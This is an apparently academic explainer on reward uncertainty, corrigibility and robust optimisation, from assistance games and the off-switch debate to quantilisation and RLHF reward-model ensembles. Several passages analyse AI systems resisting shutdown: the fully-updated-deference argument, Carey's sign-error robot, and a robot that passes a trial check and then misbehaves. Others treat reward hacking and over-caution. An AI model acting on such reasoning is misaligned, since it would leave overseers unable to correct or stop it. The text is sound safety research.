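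When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its changes early in training were wrong. Even the best PPO version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, which separates prediction from planning, built 27%. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses both predictions to plan.

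Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated person to compare this approach with two that imitate people. To create the simulated person, they recorded five people building houses and combined a model of their behaviour with planning.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies the builder's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
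| Same model, fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, human players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed others like them.

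These results show that planning under uncertainty about the reward can work with a very large number of goals. They don't cover the case where the true reward isn't among the candidates, because the assistant can represent every house as an arrangement of blocks. The comparison also leaves out full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues say is hard to apply to this game. They propose a version of their approach for language models in which a simulated user has a hidden task and another model judges whether the conversation completed it. This training would reward clarifying questions, but the simulated user and the judge would both be proxies.

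### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty to keep AI systems under control.

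Suppose a robot has narrowed a person's goal down to two equally likely possibilities. If it guesses, the result is worth 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 5. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, but less skilfully, and the result is worth 6, so shutting down is better than guessing. But if it can avoid the shutdown, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, the result is worth 10. The robot therefore defers only if people know something that it can't learn in any other way. If it expects to learn more later, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

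If the robot does learn the true reward, its resistance leaves the person better off, with 10 instead of 6. But the evidence could lead it to a wrong reward. Once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, the mean-reward theorem applies, and the robot acts like any agent with a fixed reward, even if it is still uncertain. It also has a reason to stop anyone from correcting the prior that led it to that reward.

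Arbital discusses keeping a robot deferential to people by making the true reward impossible for it to discover. But the robot has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflects the true reward, and in that case it can learn about the reward by watching them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains an exchange about this objection between Stuart Russell, an author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell's replies dispute three of its premises:

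- That the robot will end up certain of a terrible reward. Russell argues that this could happen only if its prior had ruled out the truth from the start, which a sensible prior wouldn't do.
- That any remaining error would be disastrous. If the robot's final reward is 0.1% off, in the sense that people still get 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than without the robot.
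- That the robot can avoid shutdown and keep learning at no risk to people. Continuing to observe is itself an action, and it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the robot is sure that people would allow it, it should let them decide.

Yudkowsky answers that the robot stops learning once it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks that with any prior people currently know how to write, the mean reward would then be far from human values. The robot wouldn't let people switch it off at that point, which would be safe if its prior were perfect, but would leave nobody able to correct it if the prior were flawed.

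Their disagreement is mainly about the prior, and earlier results suggest that a broad prior isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot also needs an assumption about how people choose, and a wrong one can mislead it. Russell's point about observing holds under the off-switch game's premises, but a robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan will wait only for a person who is almost never wrong.

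Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knew how to give a deep-learning system this kind of uncertainty about human goals. AssistanceZero has since done so where the human's goal is an arrangement of blocks. It doesn't address his further point that we don't know how to make a deep-learning system pursue particular things in the outside world.

### Errors in the robot's own model

A single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A robot with the correct formula learns about θ from the person's instructions. But 10% of the time, the programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky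 action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. Even if the person gives perfect instructions, the average return across robots with and without the error is about −1.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about θ. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because the robot's probabilities are wrong. Carey accepts that making the robot allow for a sign error would fix that one mistake, but argues that full protection would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable.

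Milli and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts the person's instructions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check and still do harm. It can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same name. During the trial, the person always chooses the good action and the robot predicts this perfectly. After the trial, the robot always performs the bad one.

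Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that turns the robot off on command whatever it believes. In the example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average return of 0.9. The robot may still try to avoid places where the command can reach it. A large reward for shutting down would make even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of working. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so it would avoid the command for even the slightest benefit.

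Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also rejects the idea that deference should come from uncertainty about the reward. Its agent has separate terms for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task, weighted so that a lower-ranked term can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. The agent therefore defers even in Garber and colleagues' version of the game, where an agent that simply maximised the shared reward would sometimes bypass the person. In the file-deletion example, though, always asking would lower the average from 1.75 to 1. The designer also has to specify the deference term correctly, although that may be easier to check than a prior over everything people want.

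## Choosing a policy that holds up across possible rewards

A robot that maximises its average return over the candidate rewards will accept a small chance of disaster if the likely gain is large enough. A designer who wants more protection has to give the robot a different criterion. There are four main options:

- Max-min: choose the policy with the highest return under its worst candidate reward.
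- Minimax regret: choose the policy whose largest regret under any candidate is smallest.
- CVaR: choose the policy with the highest average return over its worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%.
- A mix: maximise λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where λ is between 0 and 1.

The strip of unknown ground shows how they differ. Crossing it is worth +10 with 90% probability and −50 otherwise, an average of 4, while the detour is worth 0.

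| Criterion | Needs probabilities? | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | No | Detour |
| Minimax regret | No | Cross with probability 1/6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Yes | Detour |
| Mix of average and CVaR | Yes | Cross only if λ is above about 0.93 |

Under max-min, the robot takes the detour because crossing could return −50. Minimax regret also takes into account what the robot would lose by avoiding safe ground. A robot that crosses with probability p has a regret of 10 × (1 − p) if the ground is safe and 50 × p if it isn't. The largest regret is lowest at p = 1/6, where both are about 8.3, because any other p makes one of them larger. If the robot can't randomise, it would take the detour, which has a largest regret of 10, compared with 50 for crossing.

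The ground is bad in exactly the worst 10% of cases, so CVaR at 10% also favours the detour. A robot that averaged over a larger fraction of the worst cases would cross only if that fraction were above 60%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. The mix favours crossing if 4λ − 50 × (1 − λ) is above zero, which requires λ to be above about 0.93.

Max-min and minimax regret need only a set of candidate rewards, not their probabilities. If the chance of bad ground fell to one in a million, both would still make the same choice, while CVaR would cross. These criteria still require some judgement of probability, because someone has to decide when a reward is too unlikely to belong in the set.

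Max-min can also give up a large gain under one reward to slightly reduce a mostly unavoidable loss under another. Suppose one candidate reward gives −100 to route A and −101 to route B, while another gives 0 to A and 50 to B. Max-min always takes A, which saves 1 point under the first reward and loses 50 under the second. Minimax regret takes B 98% of the time.

### Minimax regret for a partly specified reward

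A designer may be able to say that a reward lies between two bounds without knowing its exact value. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, looked for good policies under such bounds. They solved

min over f of [max over r and g of (r · g − r · f)]

Here f and g list the discounted number of times two policies take each action in each state, so r · f is the first policy's return under the reward r. The inner part is like an adversary who picks the reward and a rival policy to make the robot's choice look as bad as possible. If the answer is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward in the set.

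The number of possible pairs of rewards and rivals is infinite, so the method collects the important ones gradually. At the unknown ground, it could run like this:

1. Start with a policy that always crosses. The worst pair is bad ground and the detour, with a regret of 50.
2. Find the best policy against that pair alone, which is always to take the detour. The worst pair is now safe ground and crossing, with a regret of 10.
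3. Find the best policy against both pairs, which is to cross with probability 1/6. No pair gives a regret above 8.3, so the search stops.

Finding the best policy against a short list of pairs is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Finding the worst pair is harder, because the adversary chooses both r and g, and the return multiplies them together. Regan and Boutilier used an optimisation with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which was practical only for small environments. Allowing fractional values for these variables made it much faster, with an average error in the minimax regret well under 10%. Max-min needs only linear programs, because its adversary chooses only a reward, not a rival policy.

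In a later paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. They speed up the search by using the fact that the rival policy the adversary chooses must be optimal for some reward in the set. If a program lists all such policies in advance, it can check them one by one with small linear programs, which took about a tenth of the time on small examples. The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers define the reward. In environments with 64 states, the list averaged about 10 policies for four numbers and 6,116 for eight, and compiling the longer list took about 22 hours. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found these policies much faster by dividing the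 possible rewards into regions with the same best policy and moving from each region to its neighbours.

### Asking only about rewards that matter

Minimax regret can also guide which questions to ask the designer. Regan and Boutilier's bound query is a yes-or-no question about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least the midpoint of its current bounds. The designer can answer without stating an exact value, and the question can take the form of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

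Suppose the robot knows only that crossing the unknown ground is worth between −50 and 10. The minimax regret is again 8.3, because the two extremes are the worst cases. The robot asks whether crossing is worth at least −20. If the answer is no, the detour is certainly best and the regret falls to zero, even though crossing could still be worth anything from −50 to −20. If the answer is yes, the robot should cross with probability 1/3, and the largest regret falls to 6.7.

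When many rewards are unknown, the robot has to decide which one to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest bounds. Another multiplies the width of the bounds by how often the robot's current policy or the adversary's rival policy would collect that reward, so the robot doesn't ask about actions that neither policy would take.

On 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, the second rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the bounds on the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. The widest-bounds rule reduced that width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly. Much of what a designer could specify about a reward therefore doesn't affect which policy is best.

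A more realistic test involved allocating computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 combinations of state and action, and working out the reward for even one allocation can require a lot of simulation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the program asked about only 12% of the combinations. When it chose questions using max-min policies instead, it asked about 68% of the combinations and ended with worse policies. Except at the start, the regret-based questions even led to better worst-case returns than the max-min ones, because the answers ruled out more of the rewards that mattered.

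These simulated users never made a mistake. A wrong answer would exclude the true reward from the set, so the bound on regret would no longer hold. Regan and Boutilier left dealing with mistaken answers to future work.

### Combining the average with CVaR

If a robot has a posterior over rewards, it can give unlikely candidates less influence than max-min does. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, called their version of the mixed criterion BROIL. It uses a definition of CVaR that turns the whole problem into a linear program. For the worst 10% of cases, this is

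CVaR = max over σ of [σ − average of max(0, σ − return) / 0.1]

The number σ is a threshold, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it. With σ = 10, crossing the unknown ground falls short by 60 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR is 10 − 6 / 0.1 = −50.

The program's variables are σ and the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Its constraints ensure that some policy could produce those numbers. The return under each sampled reward is linear in these variables, and so is each shortfall once it is above zero. BROIL can therefore solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Using a list of sampled rewards also avoids the search over a continuous set that makes minimax regret difficult.

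Brown and colleagues preferred CVaR to value at risk, which is much harder to optimise and gives only the threshold where the worst cases begin, not how bad they are. At 20%, value at risk gives crossing the unknown ground a score of +10 whether bad ground is worth −50 or −5,000.

The first test was a factory that had to decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone cost little on average but could cost a great deal, and that possible cost grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled rewards, the policy with the best average never replaced anything. The policy with the best average over the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in the two middle age groups. Giving some weight to both averages greatly improved results in the bad cases for a small loss in average return.

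In the second test, a robot received one demonstration in a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator walked to the exit on white squares, which suggested that red squares were worse but not by how much. From the top right corner, the shortest way out crossed red squares, and the policy with the best average return took it. Brown and colleagues then maximised the average over the worst 5% of cases in two ways. When they measured the robot's own return, it still took a shortcut through one red square, because some candidate rewards also penalised white squares heavily, so a long detour could score very badly too. When they measured how much better the robot did than the demonstrator, it avoided red squares entirely, because the demonstrator had also walked on white squares, so candidates that penalised them lowered both returns.

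Both versions did better over the posterior than maximum entropy IRL and an earlier max-min method, partly because those methods try to match the demonstrator's feature counts and sometimes wander instead of leaving. The comparison used the same posterior that BROIL optimised against, so it doesn't show how well BROIL would do if that posterior were wrong.

### Does the extra caution pay?

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement and to environments whose workings aren't known in advance. It scores each trial run under every candidate reward and gives extra weight to the candidates under which the current policy does worst.

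In one test, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. Its posterior over rewards came from only three comparisons between demonstrations. The mean reward for being in the white area was about as high as for picking up rubbish, so a robot that optimised the mean had little reason to collect any, and picked up 1.6 pieces per run. With the same posterior, a robot using the mixed criterion picked up 8.4 pieces and spent less time in the grey area. Some candidate rewards penalised being in the white area, so a policy had to collect rubbish to do well under all of them, and this caution prevented a form of reward hacking. The reported λ, 0.8, was the one that worked best, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to guess it.

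Putting all the weight on bad cases can also make training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases. Training probably relied on too few candidates at a time.

Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that optimise the average with policies that optimise CVaR on the 100 gridworlds they had used to test QVIRL's posterior. They scaled returns so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. For the last two columns, they evaluated every policy using ValueWalk's more accurate posterior.

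| Posterior and objective | True return | Average over the posterior | Average over its worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, optimising for the worst cases improved them by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average over the posterior by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL estimates the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. ValueWalk had a better trade-off, gaining 2.2 points in the worst cases and losing 4.4 on average, with almost no change in the true return. Optimising for the worst cases helped AVRIL far more, but AVRIL had started out worse than moving at random.

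### Where zero is

Rewards that differ by a constant often express the same preferences. Adding a constant to every option's value under one candidate reward never changes which policy has the best average across candidates, but it can change which policy has the best worst case. "Inverse Reward Design" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) shows this in its appendix by shifting every feature by the same amount.

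In the unknown-ground example, suppose the only feature is 1 for crossing and 0 for the detour, with a weight of either 10 or −50. Now subtract 1 from the feature for both options. Crossing is worth 0 whatever the weight is, while the detour is worth −10 if the ground is safe and 50 if it is bad. The difference between the options is unchanged under each candidate weight, but max-min now selects crossing instead of the detour.

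| What counts as zero | Crossing, if safe / bad | Detour, if safe / bad | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detour | 10 / −50 | 0 / 0 | Detour |
| Crossing | 0 / 0 | −10 / 50 | Cross |
| The best option for each reward | 0 / −50 | −10 / 0 | Cross with probability 1/6 |

CVaR and the mix also switch to crossing when crossing counts as zero. Minimax regret does not change, because it compares each policy with the best one for the same reward, so a constant added to that reward cancels out. The last row of the table is minimax regret in another form.

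This matters because evidence about people's choices often leaves such constants undetermined. A designer who uses max-min or CVaR therefore has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three for the cautious planner they used in Lavaland:

- The starting state is worth zero under every candidate. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The average behaviour in training is worth zero. An uncertain robot tries to behave as it did in training.
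- Each candidate scores a path by the logarithm of its probability under the maximum entropy model. A path then scores well only if it compares well with the alternatives. In the unknown-ground example, this gives almost the same numbers as the last row of the table.

Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland. The researchers think this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it had taken before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, imitating behaviour from training in an empty room would not be cautious in a crowded one. BROIL's comparison with the demonstrator has the same limitation, since it uses the demonstrator's behaviour as a safe standard.

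### The charge of over-caution

A worst-case planner treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous if it is dangerous under even one plausible reward function, whether it is actually lava or a pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car should avoid an unfamiliar object in the road, but a robot vacuum cleaner needn't avoid an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

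Their answer is to let the designer choose λ. In a simple decision, this may give little control. At the unknown ground, every λ below 0.93 leads to the same choice as complete caution. A robot can also be too cautious if it judges small risks separately. Suppose it meets 100 strips of ground, each with an independent 10% chance of being bad. If it applies CVaR at 10% to each strip, it takes 100 detours and gets nothing. If it crosses them all, it averages 400 points, and even the worst 10% of cases average about 70, so applying CVaR to the total favours crossing. This depends on the risks being independent. If all the strips are the same kind of ground, crossing them all is worth either 1,000 or −5,000 points, and applying CVaR to the total favours the detours.

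A more basic objection is that the reward should already include how much people dislike bad outcomes. Under the axioms of Bowling and colleagues, rewards represent preferences between gambles. If −50 is correct on that scale, the owner would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of −50 and a 90% chance of +10, and extra caution would count the owner's dislike of the bad outcome twice.

The best reply is that the robot's probabilities may be wrong. AVRIL's large gain is consistent with this, since its posterior was badly overconfident. But CVaR still covers only rewards that the posterior treats as possible. If none of them penalizes lava, CVaR gives the robot no reason to avoid it. The policy that is optimal for the true reward can also score badly under CVaR. In Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds, that policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior, because it entered squares that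 the demonstrations gave little information about.

Asking questions avoids part of the conflict between safety and usefulness. Regan and Boutilier's robot needs to be cautious only about what it hasn't yet asked about, and it asks first about the rewards that could lead to the largest losses. When nobody is available to answer, caution makes the most sense if mistakes are irreversible and the posterior is unreliable.

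### Quantilisation

All of these methods need a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. Quantilisation instead limits how hard the robot optimises a single proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), to address cases such as a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how common each action is in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it picks whichever human action has the highest proxy reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that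 contains a single rotten apple. Selecting as hard as possible for the wrong quality might find the rotten one.

The guarantee follows from the fact that a quantiliser takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the base actions do an average of k points of harm that the proxy misses, the quantiliser's average hidden harm is at most k/q. Suppose k is 1, the top 10% of actions average 50 points of proxy reward, and the top 1% average 70. The robot's average true reward is then at least 50 − 10 = 40 points with q = 10%, but with q = 1% the guaranteed minimum is only 70 − 100 = −30.

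The rule has to apply to whole plans, because a robot that quantilises with q = 10% at each of three steps could follow a harmful path up to 1,000 times as often as people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to policies for a Markov decision process and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this guarantee is the best available:

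- If the proxy can overestimate an action by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount, quantilisation gives the best guarantee.
- If the proxy can overestimate only by a limited amount, either plain optimisation or plain imitation gives a better one.
- If there is no limit either way, only imitation has any guarantee.

The last result holds because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harm in the average. If half of people's actions each do 1,000 points of hidden good and the other half each do 1,000 points of hidden harm, the average is zero, but the harmful actions could be the half with the higher proxy reward.

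Carey tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately poor proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilisers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the proxy in all three. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. It had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four, which may be too few to learn from.

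The method also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from, and a quantiliser can't find a solution that people would never try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting the amount of optimisation probably isn't worthwhile, because it weakens the agent's planning and execution in general. The method also gives little protection if the cap on how much more likely an action can become is large. Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of cap, since it can't make an answer more than n times as likely, yet in the riddle experiment the answer that scored highest on the proxy out of 100 was a tornado.

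### Robustness to correlated proxies

A designer may know that a proxy tracks the true reward during ordinary behaviour but be unable to list the ways it could fail elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues described this situation using a reference policy and the correlation, ρ, between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Their method, ORPO, optimises the proxy but penalises moving away from the reference policy.

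Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead applied max-min to every reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy. If we scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, any such reward has the form

ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × error

where the error is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The worst possible error gives a policy the score

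ρ × m − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the policy's average proxy reward. The χ² divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the reference, and it grows quickly when the policy favours actions the reference rarely takes. If the policy always takes an action that the reference takes with probability p, the divergence is 1/p − 1.

Suppose ρ is 0.9. One action has a proxy reward of 0.8, and the reference policy takes it half the time. Another has a proxy reward of 3, but the reference policy takes it only 1% of the time. Always taking the common action scores 0.72 − 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.46. Always taking the rare one scores 2.7 − 0.44 × 9.49, or about −1.4. The rare action has a much higher proxy reward, but there is so little evidence about it that its true reward could be lower than the reference policy's.

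The score is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy, provided the true reward is in the set and the policy does nothing that the reference never does. If the policy does take actions the reference never takes, the correlation places no limit on how bad they could be. Measuring every reward relative to the reference policy's average also sets the zero point. Like quantilisation, the method therefore needs behaviour that people already trust, but it penalises unusual actions, whereas a quantiliser limits how often it takes them.

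A robot can again become too cautious if it considers every correlated reward. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also outputs the worst-case weights, so a designer can see which features make the policy most vulnerable.

The tests included traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. The new methods had better worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true returns. The first result is expected, because the methods optimise worst-case return. A stronger test used 1,000 random linear rewards at each of several correlations for traffic and pandemic policy. The general max-min method had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best at some correlations, but it did worse in the main tests when the reward used features it hadn't seen in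 training.

Both approaches train a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference does, and part of the improvement came from better estimates. When Liu and colleagues trained this network for longer, ORPO's worst-case performance also improved, and in some tasks its policy spent less time in situations that the reference never reached. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no such situations for any policy, possibly because it missed rare ones.

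Choosing ρ remains difficult because nobody can measure a proxy's correlation with an unavailable true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of ρ for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Each value defines a different set of possible rewards, so a good worst-case return doesn't show that the set contains the true reward.

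## Uncertain reward models in language-model training

Robust methods need a set of candidate rewards or a posterior over them, but a standard reward model provides neither. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, even if the answer is unlike anything in its training data.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, but that probability doesn't measure how uncertain the scores are. If two answers get the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. The answers may be equally good, people may be split about them, or the training data may have included nothing similar, so that the scores are guesses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that the training labels also discard information, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference end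 up with the same label.

### Three ways to add uncertainty

The most common design is an ensemble, a group of reward models that developers train on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the data determine the score, the models should give similar scores, so the spread of their scores on a new answer is a rough measure of how uncertain its score is. Running several large models takes a lot of memory, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one model, which did about as well as three separate models.

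A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The last step of a reward model is to multiply the features that the network has computed by a list of weights and add up the results. This design gives the weights a Gaussian distribution, so the score is Gaussian too, with

variance = zᵀSz

Here z is the answer's list of feature values, and S contains the variances and covariances of the weights. Suppose there are two features with independent weights, and the data determine the first weight precisely (variance 0.01) but not the second (variance 4). An answer with feature values 1 and 0 has a variance of 0.01, and one with values 1 and 1 has a variance of 4.01. Calculating the variance adds little computation to scoring an answer, but it covers only uncertainty about how to weight the features, so it won't reflect the absence of a feature that matters but that the network never computed.

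In the third design, the network itself outputs a distribution, either as a mean and a standard deviation or as a probability for each of several score levels. The spread may represent ignorance, disagreement between people, or both, depending on how developers train the network.

### Ignorance and disagreement

More data can make a reward model less uncertain about what annotators prefer, but it doesn't remove disagreement among them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies disagreement that comes from hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied.

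They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers a response's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but the response loses 80% of comparisons with one that omits the information. A standard reward model would therefore score it about 1.4 points (ln 4) lower.

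Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons between answers depend on hidden context, standard training ranks the answers by how often they would be preferred to the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. The researchers also proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

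Their own method can't avoid that limit, but it helps to show where people disagree. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and its loss for a comparison is

loss = −ln Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(σ²_chosen + σ²_rejected))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose the better answer. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. Even with unlimited data, σ stays large where people disagree, so it doesn't measure ignorance.

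The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not told which was which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in value when the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness ones, and 53% with both.

They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model with several score levels did so 32% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead. With that ranking, the model correctly predicted which answers people had found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers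 tested only the scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

Using a low quantile here gives the most weight to whichever group or criterion rates the answer worst, which is different from being pessimistic because the reward is uncertain. This weighting works well when the criterion is harm, but on a question of taste it could let a small minority veto an answer, and collecting more data wouldn't change this.

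### Three rules for combining scores

An estimate of uncertainty affects training only if it changes the reward. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe a broader move in this direction, from measuring a language model's uncertainty after it answers to using uncertainty to control what it does. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward:

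- Mean: the average score.
- Minimum: the lowest score that any member gives.
- Mean minus variance: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a suspicious answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. All ten members give a plainer answer a score of 1. The suspicious answer has a mean of 1.2, so the mean rule ranks it higher. Its minimum is −2 and its variance is 2.56, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives it 1.2 − 1.28 = −0.08. The plainer answer gets 1 under every rule, so both pessimistic rules rank it higher.

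Like max-min and CVaR, the minimum and variance rules depend on where zero is, and Bradley–Terry training allows the zero to differ between ensemble members and between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. Let p be the distribution of an answer's score, such as an equal chance of each member's score. An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but pays a charge of τ × KL(Q ‖ p) for moving away from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

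min over Q of [average of r under Q + τ × KL(Q ‖ p)]

To find it, define a tilted distribution that gives more weight to low scores:

Q\*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/τ) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/τ)]

The average E is over p. Solving for r gives r = −τ × ln(Q\*(r) / p(r)) − τ × ln C. If we substitute this into the adversary's total, the terms with p cancel and leave

τ × KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − τ × ln C

The divergence is zero when Q equals Q\* and positive otherwise. The pessimistic reward is therefore

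−τ × ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

This quantity is known in finance as the entropic risk measure. If τ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, moving becomes free and the formula approaches the minimum. For a Gaussian score, E[exp(−r/τ)] equals exp(−mean/τ + variance/(2τ²)), so the formula becomes

mean − variance / (2τ)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ). For other distributions it is only an approximation, and a poor one when τ is small compared with the spread of the scores. The table applies both versions to the suspicious answer.

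| τ | Weight on the two low scores after tilting | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | −1.6 | −3.9 |

At τ = 1 the Gaussian version isn't pessimistic enough. At τ = 0.25 it gives a reward far below −2, the lowest score from any ensemble member. The exact formula always gives a reward between the lowest score and the mean.

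### Why another derivation rewards uncertainty

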